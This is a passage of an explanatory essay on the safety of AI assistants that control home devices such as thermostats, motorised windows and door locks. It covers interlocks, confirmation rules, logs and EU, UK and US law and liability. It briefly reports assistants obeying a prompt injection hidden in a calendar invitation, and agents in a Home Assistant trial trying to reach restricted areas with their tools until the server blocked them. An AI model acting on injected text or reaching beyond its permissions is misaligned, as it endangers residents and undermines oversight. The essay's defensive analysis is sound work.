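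A limit in the thermostat doesn't depend on the text. If the assistant requests *r* degrees, and the thermostat's limits are 7 and 24, the thermostat stores

*T* = min(max(*r*, 7), 24).

The thermostat's interlock keeps the setting between 7 and 24 degrees, so a request for 27 becomes 24 and a request for 2 becomes 7. This happens whether the resident asked for 27, the model misheard "21", or a stranger hid the number in an invitation. Instructing the model to stay within the limits would only make a forbidden setting less likely, but with the interlock, no command the assistant can send will produce one. A setting above 24 could get through only if the thermostat failed or a person changed its limits.

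With these limits, the thermostat would have stored 24 degrees instead of 27 on the afternoon the window opened in an empty flat. If the room had then overshot by 1.7 degrees, as in the earlier calculation, it would have reached 25.7, just below the 26 degrees that opened the window. But a little sunshine could have added the other 0.3 degrees, so the window needs its own limit. Its controller could reject any command to open, including one from a routine, when the presence sensor detects nobody. This limit depends on the sensor, which might mistake a robot vacuum for a resident.

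The assistant must not be able to change an interlock. A maximum temperature stored in an app whose settings the assistant can edit is only an ordinary setting, because the assistant can raise the maximum before turning up the heat.

Interlocks don't prevent mistakes within their limits. The boiler could still heat an empty flat to 24 degrees all weekend. Interlocks also can't make exceptions, so a sick visitor who needs 26 degrees would have to use another heater. A badly chosen interlock can be dangerous. A lock that rejects every remote command at night would stop a burglar from tricking the assistant into opening the door, but it would also prevent a resident in bed from letting in an ambulance crew.

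### A trial in Home Assistant

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, whose October 2026 study found that language models handled outages badly, also put limits on their models from outside.

Each of six models was tested in four ways. In the basic version, the model answered once, without help. In the second, software improved the model's prompts using example tasks. The third, called ReAct, let the model alternate between reasoning, acting and looking at the result. The fourth, Reflexion, added a check for repeated errors, after which the model wrote advice for itself and kept the three latest pieces.

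The test of ordinary requests used 250 random tasks from the hardest category of HomeBench, an existing test in which one request involves several devices. A Grok model with improved prompts scored highest, at 89.9%. ReAct and Reflexion slightly lowered the scores of four models and raised Grok's by less than two points. They lowered the score of Gemma, the weakest model, from 34.3% to 27.7% and 28.8% respectively.

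Averaged over the six models, the basic version scored 43.4% on the 25 outages and other failures, while the two looping methods, ReAct and Reflexion, scored 43.5% and 42.3%. These figures hardly support Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's conclusion that both looping methods did better on failures. They advise using single answers for ordinary requests and looping agents for failures, but there is little evidence for the second part of that advice.

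The researchers then connected the agents to a working Home Assistant server. Its standard interface for language models excludes all administrative tasks, so they wrote their own tools, which gave the agents more freedom than usual. To compensate, they required every tool to use a temporary token that a user could revoke at any time, and none of the tools could access the operating system or network settings.

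When the researchers asked for information from the restricted areas, the agents tried to get it with the tools they had instead of refusing. The server blocked them because they lacked permission, just as the thermostat's limit would block a request for 27 degrees.

The trial can't show whether such limits are enough for a front-door lock. The home had dummy devices and some real ones, such as a smart light, and the researchers "did not include any critical devices", to keep the risk low. They mention prompt injection as a reason for restricting the tools but report no test of it. A revocable token helps only if someone notices the agent misbehaving.

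### Countdowns, automatic locking and undo

For an action that isn't urgent, the assistant can announce what it is about to do and wait. If it says that the bedroom window will open in 30 seconds, anyone in the flat can cancel. People only have to respond if they want to stop the action, which avoids most of the burden of confirmation. But when the flat is empty, the announcement has to go to a phone, which may be on silent. A countdown also does little to protect the front door, because a burglar can wait outside until it unlocks.

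For door locks, it is more useful to limit how long the door stays unlocked. Google lists Autolock among the features in its app for compatible locks. If the assistant wrongly unlocks the door at 23:00 and nobody notices until 07:00, the door stays unlocked for eight hours. Automatic locking after five minutes would cut that to five minutes. However, it can lock out a resident who takes out the rubbish without a key or phone. A lock that senses only its bolt, and not whether the door is closed, may also extend the bolt while the door is ajar.

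A spoken "undo" takes almost no effort, but it has to restore the previous state instead of sending the opposite command. If the heating was at 19 degrees before the assistant set it to 24, undo should return it to 19, not switch the boiler off, so the system must store the old setting before every change. Undo can't reverse anything that happened in the meantime, such as a theft while the door was unlocked.

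Makers can also set different limits on an action and its reverse. In January 2026, Google added an automation that arms a security system, with the note "no disarm yet". Wrongly arming an alarm mostly causes noise, whereas people may not notice a wrongly disarmed one, even during a burglary. The same reasoning favours closing windows over opening them. It is less reliable for locking doors, which can shut people out or block their escape.

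### Records and manual controls

A log can show why the heating went off last night, though it doesn't prevent anything. To be useful, it has to record whether each command came from a voice, an app, a named user or a routine. After a prompt injection, it would also need to show that the assistant had just read an invitation.

Every adult in the home should be able to read a log of who changed the temperature or the lock's settings, and nobody should be able to delete its entries alone. That would make it harder for one partner to change the heating from work and deny it. But a full log of the door also shows when everyone came and went. Google keeps lock activity for up to 60 days, and other members may still see a person's entries after that person is no longer a member of the home in the app. Someone who leaves an abusive partner may not want that partner to see two months of their movements.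 A household can reduce this problem by keeping records of settings changes longer than records of arrivals and departures.

Manual controls matter most when everything else has failed. On the Nest × Yale lock, a person inside can turn the bolt by hand as on a traditional deadbolt, according to Google's *How to lock and unlock the Nest × Yale Lock*. On locks that have a keyhole, a metal key can turn the bolt from outside without batteries, an account or an internet connection. A partner with a key can still get in after the account holder changes the code, unless the account holder also replaces the cylinder. Keys are also a security weakness, because people lose them and copy them.

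A thermostat needs buttons or a dial that work offline, and a manual change has to last. If a resident turns the temperature down to 19°C and a routine raises it to 24°C a minute later, the dial is almost useless. The thermostat could keep the manual setting for several hours, even if the assistant or an app sends a different one. A resident who can't reach a key or a dial might need a bedside button that works the lock by radio, without going through the cloud.

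### Rules for the example flat

The table combines these controls for the flat. "Ask" means that the command needs confirmation, and "never" means that the hub or the device rejects it, not that the model is instructed to refuse.

| Action | Rule | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Switch a lamp | Allow | People notice mistakes at once |
| Set the heating from 16 to 22 degrees | Allow | The usual range |
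| Set the heating from 7 to 15, or to 23 or 24 | Ask | The question includes the temperature |
| Set the heating below 7 or above 24 | Never | The thermostat enforces both limits |
| Close the window | Allow | The motor stops if something is in the way |
| Open the window when someone is home | Ask | Google's rules would require a PIN |
| Open the window when nobody is home | Never | This includes routines |
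| Lock the door | Allow | Never during a smoke alarm; the inside knob always works |
| Unlock the door | Require a PIN | Three attempts, then automatic locking after five minutes |
| Unlock the door by a routine | Never | A carer or cleaner uses a personal code on the keypad |
| Open the window or door after reading outside text | Never | Until the assistant starts with an empty context |
| Write a routine for the heating or window | Ask | The assistant reads the whole rule back; never after outside text |
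| Change limits, PINs or users, or delete records | Never | A resident does this without the assistant |

The assistant still carries out "Lock up and turn the heating down" without asking a question, since the command only requires locking the door and setting the heating to 16 degrees. The visiting child's request for 28 degrees fails because the thermostat doesn't accept that setting. A recording of the resident's voice played on the landing fails unless it includes the PIN. If the flat is empty, the calendar invitation fails both because the assistant has read outside text and because nobody is home.

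Some of the earlier cases would go just as badly under these rules. A resident who believes that a robot on the landing is delivering cookies will say the PIN to let it in. A partner who set up the account knows the PIN and can change the limits, and the shared log would make this easier to prove but wouldn't prevent it. An old routine could still turn the heating down to 16°C every night in a home where someone needs it warmer.

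The rules would also need changing for a resident who can't leave her bed. A door that locks automatically after five minutes may lock too soon if her carer makes several trips from the car, and a spoken PIN is a poor choice if the software often misunderstands her. A bedside button could replace the PIN, and the carer could use a keypad code. She may also want the assistant to open the window without asking, because she is in the room and can tell it to close the window.

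## Appliance or robot: what the law decides and who is responsible

No law requires a household to adopt rules like those for the example flat. Product law places duties mainly on companies, depending on what kind of product each one sells. The European Union (EU) has especially detailed rules, some of which take effect between December 2026 and August 2028. Its main safety laws have no separate category for robots. A factory robot and a circular saw are both "machinery", a washing machine is a household appliance, and a home system as a whole may not be a product.

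### Machinery and household appliances

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from January 20, 2027. It defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, that has a specific application and is driven by something other than human or animal effort. This includes assemblies that work only after installation in a building. A motorised bolt and a motorised window both fit the definition.

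A washing machine also fits the definition, but the Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, along with audio equipment, information technology equipment and electric motors. These exclusions apply only to products that fall under one of two other EU laws, the Low Voltage Directive on electrical safety or the Radio Equipment Directive. Both set their own safety requirements, so an excluded appliance still has to be safe. The older machinery directive, which applies until January, has a similar exclusion.

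The regulation excludes the speaker because it is audio or information technology equipment. It probably excludes the lock too. The lock's batteries supply too little voltage for the Low Voltage Directive to apply, but its radio brings it under the Radio Equipment Directive. The remaining doubt is whether a lock is a household appliance, a term the regulation doesn't define.

The window is more likely to count as machinery. Before installation, the motor is only an electric motor, but an installer who fits it to a window creates an assembly with a moving part, and few people would call a window an appliance. The regulation can also treat similar products differently. A washing machine is not machinery under the regulation, but a motorised bed is, unless it counts as a medical device, because the regulation covers "electrically operated furniture".

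Several machines, such as those on a production line, can count as one if they serve the same purpose and are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole". The flat probably doesn't qualify, because most of its parts aren't machinery and because locking a door and heating a room serve different purposes. A lawyer could argue that the assistant controls everything for the single purpose of running a home, but this reasoning would make almost any set of connected appliances a machine.

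### If the flat counted as machinery

If the flat did count as machinery, its manufacturer would have to assess the risks before anyone used it, including risks from interactions between its parts. The European Union's consolidated text of the regulation also requires that machinery start only when someone deliberately operates a control meant for that purpose, unless it can safely run automatically. If the boiler starts because a resident says "thank you" after hearing the week's appointments, the resident hasn't started it deliberately.

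A control that performs several actions must show which one it will perform and, where necessary, require confirmation. A microphone that can operate every device in the flat is an extreme example of such a control. If a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for stopping. The flat's lock accepts commands from the speaker, phones and routines, and none of these blocks the others. A lost network connection must not create a hazard.

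The regulation also covers injuries from the moving parts. The person starting a machine must be able to check that nobody is in danger. Someone who closes the bedroom window from work can't see whether a child's fingers are in the frame. When the person can't check, the machine must either prevent the start while someone is in danger or give a warning that leaves time to get clear.

These rules would do less to prevent burglary. The regulation aims to protect property "where appropriate", but its detailed requirements define a hazard as a potential source of "injury or damage to health". This definition clearly covers a window that traps fingers, but it is much less clear that it covers one that lets in a thief.

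### Security rules for assistants and locks

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for connected hardware and software. Most of it applies from December 11, 2027, but since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Security requirements under the Radio Equipment Directive have also covered many connected devices since August 2025.

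The Cyber Resilience Act's list of "important" products includes virtual assistants for smart homes and home products with security functions, such as smart door locks. It does not include the home automation systems that connect them, although the European Parliament's *Horizontal cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* describes an earlier proposal to list those too.

Although assistants and locks are on the list of "important" products, they need an outside assessment only if they neither meet harmonised standards (European technical standards for showing compliance) nor have a suitable security certificate, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act 101*. A lock maker that follows the standards can therefore assess its own lock.

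The required protections are still useful. Makers must guard against unauthorised access, record security-related activity and protect commands from manipulation the user hasn't authorised. The last requirement seems to cover the calendar invitation, since the resident never authorised the command to open the window.

But it is unclear how much protection from prompt injection the act requires. It calls for security appropriate to the risks and bans the sale of products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". If language models' general susceptibility to injected instructions counts as such a vulnerability, no assistant that uses a language model could go on sale. A more workable reading is that a maker must block any specific attack known to work on its product. That would cover a repeat of the 2025 invitation attack, but not necessarily a new variation of it.

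The act also treats a maker's own cloud software as part of the product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so the lock company's cloud is part of the lock. Cloud services designed outside the maker's responsibility don't count as part of the product. This probably excludes a language model that a resident connects to a home server, as Bhutani did with Claude.

### When an assistant counts as high-risk AI

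The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. AI is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment under certain safety laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended these rules in July 2026. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience or automation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

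An assistant that dims lamps fits the exception, but one that controls a door someone may need during a fire is harder to classify. Even if it counts as a safety component, it probably isn't high-risk, because makers of speakers and locks can generally assess their products' physical safety themselves. The July amendment also clarifies that an outside assessment solely of matters such as radio interference isn't enough to make AI high-risk.

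The gas boiler does need an outside safety assessment, so AI that controlled its burner safety could be high-risk. But the assistant only changes the thermostat's target temperature and leaves the boiler's own protections in place.

The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk AI in products to August 2, 2028. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements for AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation by then. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should therefore no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. This doesn't change much for the flat, since few of its parts are machinery.

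### Britain, the United States and technical standards

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to connected consumer products since April 2024. It bans universal or easily guessed default passwords, and it requires makers to provide a contact for reporting security flaws and to state how long they will supply security updates. These requirements don't govern a device's physical actions, so a window motor that meets them could still open a window in an empty flat.

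The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary security label for wireless consumer devices. The White House (2025) announced its launch in January 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the programme, paused it that June over the Chinese connections of its lead administrator, UL Solutions. Neenan (2026) reports that the company stepped down in December.

FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) named the ioXt Alliance as the replacement head of the Cyber Trust Mark programme on April 13. In a press release the same day, the FCC (2026) said it still looked forward to finalising the programme's implementation. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) compares the mark to the Energy Star energy-efficiency label. Like Energy Star, the mark would help buyers compare products but wouldn't show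 how those products will behave together.

Technical standards give manufacturers more detailed tests. IEC 60335, an international series on household appliance safety, has a general part and separate parts for particular products. One covers drives for gates, doors and windows, and another covers drives for shutters and blinds. These standards address dangers such as electric shock, fire and trapped fingers.

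The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry them. The flat is none of these, but a humanoid that fetches things and opens doors would fit the first group. The humanoid's maker could therefore use the standard to assess how the robot opens the front door by hand, but the standard would not cover a speaker that opens the same door through its lock.

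### Each part of the flat and the whole

The table gives the likely position under EU law once the three laws apply in full.

| Part | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and assistant | No: audio or information technology equipment | Important product | Probably not |
| Door lock | Probably not | Important product | Probably not, even if it contains AI |
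| Thermostat | Probably not | Ordinary product | Probably not |
| Gas boiler | Probably not: another law covers gas appliances | Ordinary product, if it connects | Possibly, if AI controls burner safety |
| Motorised window | Probably | Ordinary product | Only if it contains AI that affects safety |
| Lamps and presence sensor | No | Ordinary products | Probably not |
| The flat as a whole | Probably not | Not one product, since nobody sells it | No company provides the whole |
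| A humanoid, for comparison | Probably, unless it counts as a household appliance | At least an ordinary product | Possibly |

The Cyber Resilience Act lets the maker of an ordinary product carry out the assessment. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers risks to consumers that more specific safety laws leave out. Like the Act, it applies to products, so it doesn't require anyone to assess the flat as a whole.

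The speaker and the lock are in the same security category, even though the lock could let in a burglar. The window is the part most likely to legally count as a machine. These categories therefore don't rank the devices by how much physical harm a wrong command could do.

### Whether anyone assesses the combination

The argument that existing rules miss the combined system runs as follows:

1. Safety rules apply to products as companies sell them.
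2. Some hazards arise only when products work together.
3. The resident combines the products, and no company sells the result.
4. So nobody assesses the hazards of the combination.

The first premise is mostly true but has exceptions. The European Union's Machinery Regulation treats people who make machinery for their own use as manufacturers, so a resident who fitted a motor to her bedroom window might have to write technical documentation for it. But the regulation exempts non-professional users who substantially modify their own machinery for their own use. The outcome would depend on whether she had built a machine or modified one, though an inspector seems unlikely to check.

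Makers also have duties after the sale. For example, the Cyber Resilience Act requires them to fix security flaws during a support period. But these duties cover only the maker's own product, so they don't make anyone responsible for the whole flat.

The evidence for the second premise is strong, as the window example and the experiments by Ozmen and colleagues showed.

The third premise is true of the example flat but not of every home. A landlord, alarm installer or care company may choose the devices, connect them and write the routines. Whoever designs the combination in this way could also assess it.

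The third premise has also weakened in ordinary homes, because assistants now write routines. If a resident asks for fresh air whenever the flat is warm, the assistant may choose which window to open and at what temperature. The company behind the assistant has then done some of the assembly, even though it never visited the flat or sold the window.

EU law gives good reason to doubt a further assumption the conclusion needs, that assessing each product separately leaves out its interactions with others. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, companies must consider how a product and the other products people will foreseeably use with it, including connected ones, affect each other. Under the new Product Liability Directive, courts must consider such effects when they decide whether a product was defective. The Machinery Regulation requires that connecting another device doesn't lead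 to a hazardous situation, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to limit harm to services that other devices provide.

These rules cover part of the problem with the window. Its maker can foresee that someone will write a temperature routine and forget it, so it could build in a limit that keeps the window closed when nobody is home. But the maker can't know that this household will set the routine to 26 degrees and later ask for 27.

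A laboratory also could not test every home in advance. If the flat needed a speaker, a hub, a lock, a thermostat and a window motor, and buyers could choose from ten models of each, there would be 100,000 combinations. Testing one an hour, day and night, would take more than 11 years, not counting tests of the routines people write.

Each maker should consider the kinds of interaction it can foresee, so it is too strong to say that nobody assesses the hazards of combinations. But usually nobody has to check the particular combination of devices in a particular home. This gap is widest for chains of three or more devices, where each maker can reasonably say that it foresaw only the devices connected directly to its own.

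### If the front door opens at night

Suppose the front door unlocks at three in the morning, and an intruder comes in and injures the resident. The police would look for the intruder, but the resident might also seek compensation from whoever caused the door to unlock.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, lets people claim for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless, though they must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) says the directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A lock already on the flat's door stays under the older rules, which didn't clearly cover software, but a later software update that substantially changed the lock could bring it under the new ones.

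If the language model turned an ordinary remark into an unlock command, its provider may be responsible. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The provider would probably reply that language models are known to make mistakes and that the speaker maker should have put a check between the model and the lock.

The speaker maker decides how the assistant uses the model and which commands the assistant passes on. It may also supply the model, as Google does. If the assistant obeyed a television or a stranger's invitation, the maker would be an obvious company to sue. It might argue that the speaker worked properly when it left the shop. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* lists an exemption for defects that appear later, but the exemption doesn't cover some causes within the manufacturer's control, including software updates. It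 would therefore probably not protect a company that had replaced the assistant on speakers people already owned.

The hub might be at fault if it repeated an old command after an outage, but probably not if it passed on a valid one. Some residents also use free, open-source software as their hub, supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive doesn't cover such software, so there may be no company to sue.

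The lock maker can say that its lock carried out a command from an authorised account. The resident could reply that a front-door lock should require a PIN, since its maker knew that people would connect it to assistants that mishear. This argument seems strong because other locks have such a check and the directive requires courts to consider foreseeable connections.

The resident may also have caused the error, perhaps by forgetting to delete a routine that once let in a carer. It could then be hard to show that any product was defective. If a product was defective and the resident was also at fault, a court can reduce or refuse compensation. An injured guest might have a claim against the resident under ordinary national law, which the directive leaves in place.

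More than one party may have contributed to the damage. The model might misinterpret a remark, the speaker might pass on the command without a check, and the lock might accept it without a PIN. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* explains that several companies can be jointly and severally liable for the same damage. The resident can therefore claim the whole amount from one company and leave that company to recover a share from the others.

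Liability also depends on who connected the parts. If the speaker maker chose the model, both companies may be liable for a defect in it. If the resident connected the model without the speaker maker's involvement, liability for the defect falls on the model's provider, as long as the model counts as a product.

Proving any of this could be difficult, because the relevant records may belong to four companies. The European Union's directive should help, because it allows a court to order a company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the resident shows that a defect is likely.

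The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data. It isn't clear whether a stolen laptop counts as damaged property, and money wasted on heating probably doesn't. The intruder's part in the harm doesn't reduce a company's liability. But if a controlling partner opened the door through the shared account, the lock may have worked as designed, and the resident would have to rely mainly on criminal and family law.

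### Who can investigate, stop or recall a system

Authorities have strong powers over products and much weaker ones over combinations. The table shows the position in the EU.

| What went wrong | Who can investigate | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe lock or speaker | The national product safety authority | The authority or the maker, by a recall or an update |
| Unsafe motorised window | The national authority for machinery | The authority or the maker, by a repair or recall |
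| Assistant that breaks the AI Act | The EU's AI Office or a national authority | The authority, or the company by changing its software |
| Dangerous routine in one home | The resident, or the police if there may be a crime | Anyone in the home with access to the routine |
| Dangerous combination of safe products | Each authority, but only for its own products | The resident, by disconnecting a device |

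A manufacturer that learns its machinery does not comply with the rules must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must tell the authorities if it presents a risk. This works when one product is at fault, but if the thermostat, the routine and the window each worked as they should, there may be nothing to recall.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises certain AI systems, including ones whose provider also developed the underlying model. Under the July amendment to the European Union's AI Act, it can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its AI systems and order it to keep data. The office can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which sets few requirements for an ordinary home assistant. If an assistant opened a window, the office could obtain its records and still find that it had broken no rule in the Act.

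In Britain, the Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the product security law and can order a company to stop selling a product or to recall it. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission handles recalls of dangerous consumer products. A lock that lost the Cyber Trust Mark would keep working without the label.

The company that runs the assistant can often act faster than any authority. It can block a type of command in every home at once, much as Google changed its cloud software after the invitation attack. It is also the only party likely to notice when the same bad combination occurs in thousands of homes. The laws described here don't clearly require it to look for such patterns when no single product is defective.

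### Three ways to regulate the home

Bruce Schneier's case for government action rests on the limits of the market. In the interview *Bruce Schneier on New Security Threats from the Internet of Things*, he says makers of cheap connected devices lack the security teams and means of updating that phone and computer makers have. Buyers don't necessarily demand better. According to eWeek's *IBM's Schneier* (2017), he said the owner of a home video recorder that attackers had taken over probably wouldn't care as long as it worked. He also argued that markets are driven by short-term profit and can't solve collective problems. Cars, aircraft, radio and television, he said, all led to new government agencies.

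Schneier's argument is a good one for requiring security updates, because much of the harm from an insecure device falls on people other than its owner. It is weaker for an automatic window in its owner's flat, since the owner already has good reason to want a safer one. But the owner can't easily compare the safety of windows before buying, and a tenant or partner may have had no say in choosing one. Since Schneier made the argument, Britain and the EU have passed laws on security updates, but neither has created a regulator for the combined home.

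The usual objection to more rules is that they raise costs and discourage new products. The EU itself gave this reason when it amended the AI Act. It found that compliance was more burdensome than it had expected, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. About 98% of machinery companies are small or medium-sized, and they may find new paperwork harder to handle than Google or Amazon would.

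Rules can also make products less useful, as Nuki's customers found when Google Home couldn't handle actions that need a PIN. A resident who can't reach the door could lose a helpful feature because of a rule meant to protect her. But the EU's experience is mainly evidence against late standards and overlapping assessments, and it doesn't show that a temperature limit in a thermostat costs too much.

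Governments could regulate the whole home system as a robot. This would match the hazards best, because someone would have to check how the heating, the routine and the window work together. Machinery law already has suitable rules on deliberate starting, confirmation and stopping. The difficulty is deciding who counts as the manufacturer. If it were the resident, she would need a new assessment each time she added a lamp or a routine, and an inspector would need to enter her home to check it. If it were the company behind the assistant, it would become responsible for devices it had never tested and might refuse to connect them.

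A second approach is to regulate each actuator by the harm it can do, whoever or whatever gives the command. Limits like those for the example flat would then be compulsory. The Machinery Regulation already uses criteria such as the severity and reversibility of the harm, and the chances of avoiding it, to decide which categories of machine need stricter assessment. A lock would rank well above a lamp on the same criteria. A laboratory could test each limit on a single product.

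This approach is weak because the same actuator can be harmless in one home and dangerous in another. A burglar would struggle to get in through a fifth-floor window, and a strict check on a lock could keep a carer from reaching someone in bed. Limits on single devices also miss harm that occurs while every device stays within its limits. Makers might also choose the category with the fewest duties, as the gap for shutters in Google's PIN rules allows. A law would therefore need to classify a motor by what it can open, not by what its maker calls it.

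The third option is to keep the appliance rules and improve security. Most of the laws already exist, and makers know how to work with them. This option also fits the evidence on harm so far, which includes many demonstrations but few documented injuries from assistants opening windows or doors by mistake. Regulators could reasonably wait for accident reports before adding more rules, but this works only if people recognise such accidents and report them. Better security would also not stop authorised commands from interacting badly, or an account holder from using the heating to control a partner.

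The approaches can be combined, and the actuator rules seem the most useful addition to the security laws. They deal with the worst single actions without requiring anyone to define a robot or inspect a home. Assessing the whole system makes sense where one company supplies all of it. A care provider that installs a lock, a window motor and an assistant for a client who can't leave her bed knows which devices she has, who visits and what she needs in an emergency. The provider could test the devices together before leaving her alone with them, and again when it changes a routine.
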